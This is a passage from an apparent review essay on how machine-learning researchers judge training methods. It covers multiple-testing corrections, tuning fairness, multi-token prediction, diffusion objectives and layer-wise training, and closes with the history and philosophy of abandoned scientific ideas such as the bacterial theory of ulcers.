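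The verdict on HyperConnections, which carry information between layers along several parallel paths, needs particular caution. The method scored two points below the baseline at 1.2B and failed to train at 3B, but Zhao and colleagues built only a simplified version, because their code could not mix the paths at the input to each layer. They also state that DeepSeek-V3 used HyperConnections. This appears to be a mistake, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's architecture without them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later model that uses a modified form, which constrains how the paths mix to make training more stable. The instability may therefore be a fault of the original version that a variant can fix.

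### Correcting for many tests

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the method actually does nothing. With the usual 5% threshold, a useless method has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a "significant" result. If a team tests 19 useless methods, the chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

This assumes that the tests are independent. They aren't quite, because they share a baseline.

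The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 19 methods then needs a p-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real gains harder to detect. The figures below assume a σ of 0.208, three baseline runs and one run of each new method.

| | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
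| Observed gain needed | 0.47 points | 0.72 points |
| Chance of a false alarm among 19 useless methods | About 62% | At most 5% |
| Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 points | 55% | 18% |

By this calculation, HybridNorm's gain of 0.67 isn't significant after correction. Zhao and colleagues reached a different answer because they divided each gain by σ alone and left out the uncertainty in the baseline average. Softpick's gain of 0.93 is still significant if σ is close to the value estimated from three runs.

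Softpick was also run three times, and all three runs beat all three baseline runs. A test on those six scores gives a p-value of 0.0053, which is strong for a single comparison but above the corrected threshold of 0.0026. Zhao and colleagues argue that this test needs no correction because it concerns only one method. However, they repeated Softpick because it was the strongest change of its type, so its selection from a larger group still matters. Softpick probably helps, but the evidence is weaker than one would infer from a corrected p-value of 0.00015.

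The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction. It limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant, rather than the chance of any false result. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list × 0.05/19, and accepts every result up to that point. Zhao and colleagues found that this procedure added QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU² to the list of gains. All three also scored above the baseline at 3B.

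None of these procedures can show that a method is useless. QK-Norm + GeGLU gained 0.34 points at 1.2B, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.81. That interval includes gains that many developers would want, so "unresolved" describes the result better than the "do not transfer" in the paper's title.

The right significance threshold depends on how the result will be used. A developer about to commit to a large training run should require strong evidence, but a researcher choosing what to test again can accept more false positives, because the next test should catch them. If Zhao and colleagues had run 3B tests on only the two changes that survived Bonferroni correction, one would have failed to train, and they would have missed gains of roughly a point from six other changes.

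### The dispute over tuning

Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed because tuning each method separately would bring back unequal effort. If a team spends a month tuning its own method and an afternoon tuning the baseline, the results partly reflect the extra tuning. Tuning also takes a lot of compute. Trying ten settings for each of the 19 changes would have taken 190 runs at 1.2B, compared with the 26 in their main comparison.

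But the comparison is biased if the fixed settings suit the baseline better. HybridNorm failed to train at 3B parameters with the shared learning rate, and a lower one might have worked. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that their results hold under the shared recipe.

The best measurements of how tuning affects verdicts come from research on optimisers. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser, and many papers claim that a rival reaches the same loss with much less training. The review *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a poorly tuned AdamW makes a new optimiser look better than it is, and that using AdamW's settings for the new optimiser can make it look worse.

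*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned 11 optimisers, including AdamW, and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Several earlier papers had compared their optimisers with AdamW at settings taken from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate made this baseline up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters, enough to cancel a claimed doubling of speed.

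Giving every optimiser the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its advantage over MARS, another optimiser. A small mistake in one setting could therefore reverse a ranking.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed the conclusion that newer optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrinks in larger models. Tuning a large model is usually too expensive, so researchers tune a small one and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimiser's settings should change with model size. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion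 parameters. When the team kept the settings constant as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared.

One of their tests shows how a reasonable shared rule can favour the baseline. Making the learning rate and weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width works well for AdamW, but when they applied the same rule to Muon, its advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. The settings alone can therefore make an advantage nearly vanish at scale. This doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues chose poor settings, because the two studies used different batch sizes, and Wen and colleagues had fitted separate scaling rules for each optimiser.

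These estimates are sensitive because loss falls very slowly as computing power increases. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation, then for small changes

relative change in C ≈ −(relative change in loss) ÷ α

With α at 0.05, a low estimate for language models, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in computation. A slightly wrong learning rate can easily make that much difference.

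Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU hours. AdEMAMix and MARS performed best in their largest ordinary models, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon and SOAP beat MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size in the smaller models, and to learning rates in the larger ones, where Semenov and colleagues had reused some settings from smaller experiments.

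Another approach is to make the amount of tuning part of the rules. AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, has one track in which entrants supply a range of settings for the organisers to sample, and another in which a single configuration must work on nine training tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 entries in the second track. The second-place entry was submitted as AdEMAMix, but its settings made it effectively a well-tuned AdamW.

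Such rules reward methods that are easy to use, which matters to anyone who can't do much tuning. But they can also rank a useful method low because it misses a pass mark. In AlgoPerf, an entry gets no credit on a task unless it reaches a target score within the time limit. Muon ranked sixth with the official targets but first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made them 12% easier.

A fixed recipe tests whether a method helps when someone adds it to an existing system without further work, while tuning each method separately tests how well it can do with effort. A developer may care only about the first. But a method that fails under a fixed recipe may still be worth tuning, so the failure doesn't prove that the idea doesn't work.

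### What carries over to training objectives

Apart from T5's comparison, this evidence concerns architectures and optimisers, but the same statistics apply to objectives. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz compared 14 auxiliary tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Using their largest estimate of the noise, a Bonferroni correction would raise the significance threshold to about 1.1 points. Quick Thoughts' gain of 1.5, FastSent's gain of 1.2 and next sentence prediction's loss of 1.3 would all still be significant.

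Training objectives are also harder to compare fairly than architectures, because researchers usually can't compare their losses directly and have to rely on downstream scores. The scale results are only suggestive for objectives, since nobody has shown that their rankings change between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters as the rankings of these architectural changes did.

The problem of settings is probably worse for objectives. A new activation function can inherit nearly all its settings from the baseline, but an auxiliary objective adds settings the baseline lacks, such as the weight of its loss. Even under a "fixed" recipe, someone must choose these for each objective. In Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's experiments, changing only how training combined the tasks could shift the score by 3.3 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of their 14 tasks.

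## Objectives that returned at another scale or for another use

A common training recipe fixes the model size, the amount of training text and the evaluation tasks as well as the learning rate. An objective that fails under one set of these conditions may help under another. The clearest case is multi-token prediction, which researchers have tested at many model sizes with conflicting results.

### Predicting several tokens at once

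Given "The early", a next-token model gets one error signal, for "bird". A multi-token model must also predict "catches", "the" and "worm" from the same two words. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 method for generating text faster and a 2020 pretraining objective. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to decoder-only models, now the dominant type, which process and generate text from left to right.

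Most of their model's layers form a shared trunk, which turns the text so far into an internal representation. Several output heads, each one layer deep, read that representation, and each predicts the token at a fixed distance. With *n* heads, the loss at position *t* is

loss = −[log P(token *t*+1 | text up to *t*) + log P(token *t*+2 | text up to *t*) + … + log P(token *t*+*n* | text up to *t*)]

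They removed a layer from the trunk for every head they added, so the compared models had equal numbers of parameters. After training, they could discard every head but the first and use what remained as an ordinary next-token model.

They trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. These are the percentages of MBPP's short programming problems that each model solved in a single attempt:

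| Parameters | Next token only | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

Four-token prediction cut the smallest model's score by almost half and raised the largest model's by 17%. A team that ran its ablation at 0.3 or 0.6 billion parameters would have dropped the objective. If it also followed Hugging Face's rule that a change which hurts at small scale will not help at large scale, it would never have tried the objective again. Gloeckle and colleagues think this "usefulness only at scale" likely explains why others had overlooked the method. Their error bars cover the choice of test problems but not the choice of seed, so no single result proves much, but the steady improvement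 with model size is harder to attribute to chance.

Multi-token prediction helped only at scale on coding tasks, but the results on other tasks were different. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text, two-token prediction made no difference on six standard benchmarks, and four-token prediction did slight harm. Both versions wrote better summaries. On school mathematics, the two-token model was ahead after 200 billion tokens of training but behind after 500 billion. In an experiment with children's stories, models with up to 30 million parameters learned to complete a repeated name much better with two-token prediction, but the advantage was gone by 100 million parameters.

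### DeepSeek's version

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a modified version of the objective in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model predicts only one additional token, and the extra module receives the correct next token before making its prediction. In the example, it receives "bird" before predicting "catches", which is presumably easier than predicting "catches" from "The early" alone. DeepSeek multiplied the extra loss by 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and by 0.1 for the rest.

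The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes an ablation on two smaller models. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | 15.7B, without | 15.7B, with | 228.7B, without | 228.7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programs) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| NaturalQuestions (facts) | 22.7 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
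| Held-out text, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.657 |

Eight of the nine task scores rose at each size. The larger model's biggest gain was 9.2 points on HumanEval, but that benchmark has only 164 problems, so the gain amounts to 15 more problems solved. Without HumanEval, the larger model's average gain falls from 1.8 points to 0.9. DeepSeek reports no repeat runs, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that the ablation does not account for the extra training time the module needs.

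The objective barely changed how well either model predicted held-out text, so a team that judged it by that measure would have concluded that it did nothing.

DeepSeek had another use for the extra module. An ordinary model makes a full pass through all its layers for every token it writes. The module can cheaply guess one token further ahead, and the main model then checks the guess during its next pass. If guesses are right with probability *p*, each pass yields on average

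1 + *p* tokens

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that *p* is 80% to 90% in practice, which gives 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass, and that the model generates text 1.8 times as fast. Gloeckle and colleagues had sped up generation threefold on code with three extra heads. Later developers have tuned the objective for faster generation. According to *GLM-5* (2026), DeepSeek trained one module but used it to guess two tokens, which made the second guess less reliable. GLM-5's developers trained three modules that share parameters. On their own prompts, their model accepted 2.76 tokens at a time on average, against 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

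Multi-token prediction can make a model generate text faster, so developers have a reason to keep it even if it doesn't improve the model's answers. An ablation that only scores answers doesn't measure this speedup.

### A rejection at one billion parameters

At least one team rejected multi-token prediction after a small test. *KORMo* (2025) describes how the developers of an open Korean-English model tried out design choices on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 60 billion tokens of English web text. DeepSeek-style multi-token prediction averaged 41.35, and next-token prediction averaged 43.38. The developers attributed the failure to the small model and limited data, and chose next-token prediction for the final model, which has 10.8 billion parameters.

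The KORMo team suspected that their result would not carry over to larger models but acted on it anyway, which is understandable with a limited budget. But 10.8 billion parameters is well inside the range where Gloeckle and colleagues had found gains on code. The KORMo team had tested the small model only on multiple-choice questions, where those gains don't appear even at 7 billion, so they were very unlikely to detect a benefit even if there was one. If they cared mainly about multiple-choice scores, though, they may have lost nothing.

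Accuracy on ARC Easy fell from 65.2% to 49.1%, while accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, rose from 23.0% to 27.6%. The team suggests that multi-token prediction gave a stronger signal for reasoning and recall. But guessing would score 25% on OpenBookQA, so neither model shows much sign of having learned that task. The 16-point fall on ARC Easy, the easier task, looks more like the result of a training run that went badly.

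Czinczoll and colleagues found some support for that suspicion. They trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters, with five seeds for next-token prediction and three for each alternative. On CORE, a collection of 22 datasets, next-token prediction averaged 40.4 and DeepSeek's version averaged 35.8. Scores for DeepSeek's version also varied almost four times as much between seeds, so a single run of it at this size is unreliable. Gloeckle and colleagues' design scored about one point below next-token prediction, and a variant with simpler heads scored half a point below, which is within the noise.

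All three multi-token models did better than the next-token model on Countdown, a planning puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The next-token model solved 46.4% of new problems. The multi-token models solved between 47.8% and 58.9%, and generally did better when trained to look further ahead. At this size, a developer could reject or adopt the objective depending on which of the two tests they chose.

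### Ranking the upcoming tokens

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that exact prediction several tokens ahead is too hard to be a good auxiliary objective. They ask the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. If a token next appears *d* places ahead, within a window of *W* places, its score is *W* − *d*. After "The early", with a window of four, "bird" scores 3, "catches" 2, "the" 1 and "worm" 0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into target weights:

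weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens in the window

This gives "bird" 64% of the weight, "catches" 24%, "the" 9% and "worm" 3%. An extra output layer learns to match these weights, and its loss is added to the next-token loss.

Under this formula the next token always gets at least 63% of the weight, however long the window, so the objective stays close to next-token prediction. That may be why it interferes less. Window size should also hardly matter, because the tokens beyond the fourth carry less than 2% of the weight combined. Zuhri and colleagues tried five windows, from 4 to 4,096 tokens, on models of 340 million parameters. The five runs are better read as near-repeats of one experiment than as evidence that different tasks benefit from different amounts of lookahead, as they suggest. Scores on SciQ, a set of science questions, varied from 75.7 to 79.8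 across the runs, but the average over seven accuracy scores varied only from 37.4 to 37.7, against 36.6 for next-token prediction. The runs may share a seed, so this spread may understate the noise, but the gain of about one point looks real.

For larger models they published one run per objective. The averages below cover nine benchmarks:

| Objective | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
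|---|---|---|
| Next token | 44.6 | 50.0 |
| Four tokens, Gloeckle and colleagues' design | 44.9 | 49.2 |
| Four tokens, DeepSeek-style | 44.3 | 48.6 |
| Token order | 46.5 | 51.4 |

Token order did best at both sizes, though half of its lead at 7 billion parameters comes from one benchmark, TriviaQA. Gloeckle and colleagues' design went from slightly ahead to slightly behind as the models grew, the reverse of the trend on code.

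Zuhri and colleagues' DeepSeek-style result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's own design, because their version differs from it. DeepSeek-V3 predicted two tokens, the next and one more, though they write that it predicted three. Their version predicts four, and their formula gives the extra losses full weight, where DeepSeek used a weight of 0.3 and later 0.1. After further training on mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-style model solved 7.5% of GSM8K's problems, against 53.5% for the next-token model. They suspect overfitting.

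They also tested the objectives on a maze-like puzzle. The model reads a list of links that form several paths from a starting point, then must write down the path that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because the model can copy each later link from the list. Next-token training rewards the copying and doesn't teach the first step. With five paths of length five, next-token prediction solved 0.1% of the puzzles, both four-token designs solved about 19%, and token order solved all of them. Token order did worse than both four-token designs at fast generation. On Wikipedia text, the 7-billion-parameter token-order model accepted 1.5 tokens per pass, compared with 2.4 for Gloeckle and colleagues' design and 3.0 for the DeepSeek-style model.

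Judging by most general benchmarks, leaving multi-token prediction out of small models was therefore a sound choice. Applying the same conclusion to large models that write code, or to companies that pay for every pass through a model, would have been a mistake. It is still unclear whether multi-token prediction improves large models' general knowledge and reasoning.

### Masked prediction after BERT

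T5 had done best with span corruption, in which an encoder reads the damaged text in both directions and a decoder writes out the missing spans. Most large models since then have used only a decoder and been trained on next-token prediction. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) attributes this change to inefficiencies in span corruption. Only about 15% of the tokens contribute to the loss, as with BERT. The number of missing tokens also varies between examples, so developers have to pad the shorter ones, which wastes computing power.

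They compared the designs at 6 to 100 million parameters, after giving every model a short extra round of training on continuing a passage. At the largest size, the encoder-decoder's loss was about 0.7 higher than those of the other designs. Part of that gap may come from the test, since decoder-only models are trained to continue passages from the start. The gap doesn't contradict T5's result, because T5's developers compared scores on downstream tasks after fine-tuning.

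Interest in encoder-decoders has returned because they need less computation to run. The encoder processes a prompt once, and after that only the decoder runs for each new token. Alexander and colleagues keep this division but replace the older training objective with next-token prediction, with every token counting towards the loss. They estimate that their model needs a third of the memory that a decoder-only model uses to store processed text, though its loss was about 0.2 higher.

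Gap-filling is also still used as a way of arranging data. DeepSeek took a tenth of its training documents, moved a passage from the middle of each to the end, and marked the gap, so that an ordinary next-token model learned to fill it.

Diffusion language models brought masked prediction back more fully, as a way to write text from scratch. BERT always saw most of a sentence. A diffusion model trains on every degree of damage. For each text, the training program picks a masking rate *r* at random between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability *r*, and scores only the hidden ones:

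loss = −(1/*r*) × sum of log P(hidden token | visible tokens)

The factor 1/*r* makes up for lightly masked texts having fewer hidden tokens. The model generates text by starting with only masks and filling in some at each step until none remain.

### When text runs short

The main argument for diffusion models is that they make better use of repeated data. Developers can buy computing power faster than people write new text, so they may have to train on the same text many times. A next-token model then has to make the same predictions on every pass and starts to memorise the text, whereas a diffusion model has to make new ones because different parts of the text are masked at random each time.

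*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that next-token models do better when there is enough fresh text for the computing budget, but diffusion models overtake them when the same text is repeated many times. Ni, Liu and colleagues found the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). In one test, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with a computing budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 150 passes, and the diffusion model did better. Adding noise to the next-token model's inputs and parameters helped but did not close the gap.

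Other researchers suspected the baseline. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models of 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 passes:

| Training method | Average on six tasks |
|---|---|
| Next token | 46.83 |
| Next token, with randomly masked input | 47.98 |
| Diffusion | 48.08 |
| Next token, with stronger weight decay | 49.95 |
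| Next token, with dropout | 51.30 |

Masking the input of a next-token model produced nearly all of diffusion's gain, so the diffusion loss itself contributed little. Two common ways to reduce memorisation worked even better: stronger weight decay, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. But the comparison is uneven, because Gao, Luo and colleagues did not apply either one to the diffusion model.

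Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, gave strong weight decay to both. These are the losses for a model of 257 million parameters and 100 million different tokens:

| | Next token | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappeared, leaving the next-token model ahead by 0.06. That gap doesn't show that diffusion is worse, because the loss reported for diffusion is an upper bound on its true loss. The researchers had also tuned several settings for the next-token model and applied only the tuned weight decay to the diffusion model. The fairest reading is a tie. Much of diffusion's earlier lead came from a weight-decay setting that suits a single pass through fresh text. Ni and colleagues' larger test on Python code hasn't been checked in this way, since nobody in these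 studies repeated it with a well-tuned baseline.

Xu and colleagues then found a way for masking to improve on the better baseline. They kept next-token prediction and added a second copy of its loss, computed on the same text with random tokens masked. Across five model sizes and five seeds, this lowered the loss in every matched pair. The gain grew from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the change helps as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It requires a second pass through the model for each batch, so a team with plenty of fresh text and little computing power would be right to skip it.

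Such a team might want the opposite trade. In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) average several consecutive tokens into one and train the model to predict the next group as an unordered bag. After a quarter to a third of the training steps, they return to next-token prediction. With the same amount of compute, this lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's loss from 2.81 to 2.68, but it used 105 billion training tokens instead of 42 billion. An ordinary model trained on 105 billion tokens reached 2.64, but used 2.5 times as much compute. A model trained only on the bag objective generates nonsense, so anyone who evaluated it before the switch would have rejected the objective.

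Developers of large text generators had good reason to abandon masked prediction when text was plentiful. Text later became scarcer relative to computing power. The first estimates of what developers had given up were too high because the baseline had not been adjusted to the new conditions.

### Training one layer at a time

In the early 2000s researchers struggled to train networks with many layers, because the error signal tended to fade on its way from the output back to the lowest layers. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got round this with layer-by-layer pretraining. They trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data, so that each learned to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network together.

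By about 2012, most researchers had stopped pretraining networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data. Better starting weights and a simpler activation function let the error signal reach the early layers, while GPUs and large labelled datasets made it practical to train deep networks from scratch. AlexNet, the image classifier that won a major competition in 2012, had all its layers trained together. Pretraining on unlabelled data later returned with models like BERT, but with all the layers trained at once.

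Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, returned to local training for a different purpose. Their aim was to spread a model over many small machines that communicate slowly. They split the network into two or four blocks and gave each its own loss, so that no error signal had to travel back between machines. All the blocks train at the same time, unlike the layers of 2006, and no joint training follows. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than with ordinary end-to-end training:

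| Local training method | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple output heads | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Heads with a Transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| The same, plus two-token prediction in the first block | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

End-to-end training did better in every comparison, by much more than the run-to-run noise of about 0.0025. A loss gap of 0.062 means about 6% higher perplexity. The later blocks barely improved on the first block's output, apparently because each block learned to predict the next token itself instead of producing output that the next block could use. Training the first block to predict two tokens helped with this problem, but training every block that way made the results worse.

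With the best method, splitting the 400-million-parameter model into four parts cut the peak memory each machine needed from 29.2 to about 15.8 gibibytes. The extra heads increased the training computation by 48%, which the comparison doesn't count. Researchers were right to drop layer-by-layer training once they could train whole networks, and these results give no reason to bring it back where people can still train the whole network at once. It may suit people whose machines can't hold the model.

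### Why revivals do not give an error rate

It is tempting to count cases like these and conclude that researchers often dismiss good objectives. The count can't support that, because the number of revivals depends on three things:

revivals = methods dropped × share dropped wrongly × chance that someone revives a wrongly dropped method

The number of methods that were revived doesn't show how often researchers wrongly dismiss good ones. Suppose researchers dropped 1,000 methods in each of two fields, and others later revived 10 in each. If the researchers were wrong about only those 10 in the first field but about 200 in the second, where just one in twenty was revived, the rate of false dismissal is 1% in the first and 20% in the second. For training objectives, nobody knows how many methods researchers have dropped or how likely a good one is to be revived.

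A researcher who retries an old idea and fails has little to publish, so revivals look more typical than they are. The KORMo result is public mainly because that team documented all its design tests. If a method was wrongly abandoned and nobody retries it, no paper reports the mistake. Some revivals may also be mistaken. If researchers had stopped at the first diffusion results, they would have credited the objective with an advantage that disappears with stronger weight decay.

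Revived objectives are hard to count because the total depends on what qualifies as a revival. Gloeckle and colleagues describe multi-token prediction as a method that others had overlooked rather than tested and rejected, so it qualifies only if neglect counts as dismissal. Layer-by-layer training qualifies only if a return for a different purpose counts.

To estimate how often dropped objectives work at another scale or for another use, researchers would have to list the objectives the field has dropped, draw a random sample, fix the model sizes, data and tasks in advance, and publish every result. Large comparisons that train every method with the same recipe come closest, because they report failures as well as successes. But their organisers chose from published proposals, not from methods the field had abandoned.

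## What historians and philosophers have found about abandoned ideas

Historians of science have examined a few abandoned ideas closely, though they haven't drawn a random sample either, and philosophers have worked out what it means to give up an idea too soon. Two of the best-known cases are the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers and the neural networks of the 1960s. In both cases, most researchers had already left before the appearance of the famous negative result that is usually said to have ended the research.

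### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time developing it whether or not one believes it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) uses the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit, which includes stating a hypothesis precisely, applying it to new areas and testing its consequences, but not believing it or even thinking it probable.

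Accepting a theory and pursuing it require different evidence. Laudan judged whether a theory was acceptable by how well it had solved problems so far, and whether it deserved pursuit by how fast it was solving them compared with its rivals. A new theory with few results can therefore deserve pursuit long before it deserves acceptance. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, treats the rate of progress as only one consideration. A research programme may also deserve pursuit because it addresses more important questions or approaches them in a better way. Lichtenstein argues that many apparent disputes about which theory is better now are really about which one is worth working on.

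Researchers use an ablation to decide whether a component should go into the next model, which is much like Laudan's question about acceptance. Deciding to leave the component out doesn't settle the separate question of whether anyone should keep working on the idea.

To decide what deserves pursuit, Duerr and Fischer follow the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and weigh expected gains against costs. In its simplest form, the rule is to pursue an idea if

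chance of success × value of success + chance of failure × value of what a failure would teach > cost

Suppose a new objective has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the cost of a large training run by 20%, and a proper test costs 1% of that run. The expected saving is 2%, twice the cost of the test, so the team has a good reason to try the objective even if it will probably fail and a failure would teach nothing. Some projects are worthwhile even if they fail. Physicists planning the Large Hadron Collider expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs boson. Duerr and Fischer doubt that researchers can usually put numbers on these quantities, and rely instead on the judgement of people who know the field.

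Whether to pursue an idea also depends on who is deciding. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that a scientist can think a rival theory well worth pursuing without working on it. A research centre might even pass over one of its best ideas because it would use the whole budget, and fund two cheaper projects instead. Each choice can be sensible, but if every group makes the same one, nobody pursues the idea, even though nobody judged it worthless.

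### Questions that disappear

When a field changes its approach, it can lose questions and explanations along with the old theory. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss, after the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. The standard example is phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed things released when they burned. They thought metals contained phlogiston and ores lacked it. This shared ingredient explained why metals resemble each other much more than their ores do, and chemists lost that explanation when they abandoned the theory.

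Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, in which burning substances combine with oxygen, explained far more, including why metals gain weight when they turn to powder in a fire. But Lavoisier treated metals as elements with no common ingredient, so he could not explain why they resemble each other. Physicists did not explain the shine and conductivity of metals until the twentieth century, when they traced these properties to the behaviour of electrons.

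The philosopher Hasok Chang argues that scientists sometimes abandon ideas like phlogiston without good reasons, and that doing so has been unproductive. Šešelja and colleagues take the argument to mean that phlogiston still deserved pursuit. The example of metals shows only that chemists lost a good question, which they could have kept while still dropping phlogiston.

Kuhn also explained why later scientists rarely notice such losses. He observed that textbook writers present earlier scientists as if they had worked on today's problems, and that students seldom read the original works, where they would find problems their profession has discarded. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes the passage.

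Once developers stopped using next sentence prediction, they had little reason to find out why removing it lowered BERT's QNLI score so much. An answer might have shown what masked-word training fails to teach.

### Palmer and the stomach-ulcer bacteria

In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors disagreed about whether acid, bacteria, stress or an "ulcer personality" caused peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that turned out to be the main cause of ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize.

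Palmer had used haematoxylin and eosin, a common stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Silver stains show them better, as Freedberg and Barron had emphasised in 1940 in a paper that Palmer cited.

His large sample could not make up for the stain. The share of people who test positive is

share who carry the bacteria × chance that the stain shows them

Palmer found no positives among 1,180 people. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the share of people carrying the bacteria multiplied by the share of carriers the stain detects is below about 0.25%. If the stain always worked, fewer than one person in 400 would carry the bacteria. If it worked in only one carrier out of 200, an invented figure, half the population could carry them and Palmer's result would still be unsurprising. Similarly, when a comparison changes two things at once, extra fine-tuning seeds reduce the noise but don't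 remove the confound.

According to the usual account, Palmer's study persuaded doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and so ended research on the bacterial theory for decades. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) trace this account mainly to Warren and Marshall themselves. A later history that Marshall co-wrote described the field "as if frozen in ice". In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman used the story to illustrate a simulation of how a community can drop a good theory too soon.

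In reply to the received view, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued in 2014 that the bacterial theory still deserved pursuit in the 1950s, because researchers had open lines of inquiry and could have answered each of the main objections. Researchers could have checked Palmer's result with a silver stain, already routine in syphilis research. Others objected that bacteria could not survive stomach acid, but two researchers had noted in 1925 that some kinds resist acid better than others. By the end of the 1950s, doctors could also have tested whether antibiotics helped ulcer patients.

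Šešelja then investigated with Bartosz Radomski and Kim Naumann whether Palmer had caused the decline at all. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They searched the full texts of the 162 relevant papers they obtained for words such as "bacteria" and "spirochete", and read each passage they found. Only four papers named bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those listed them among several possibilities. The string "acid" appeared in 145 papers. Interest in the bacterial theory had therefore faded before Palmer published.

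A broader search compared the decade before Palmer's study with the one after it:

| PubMed entries on peptic ulcers | 1943–1953 | 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning bacteria | 10 | 13 |
| Mentioning acid | 71 | 136 |
| Mentioning vagotomy, an operation to reduce acid | 234 | 205 |
| All | 2,579 | 3,251 |

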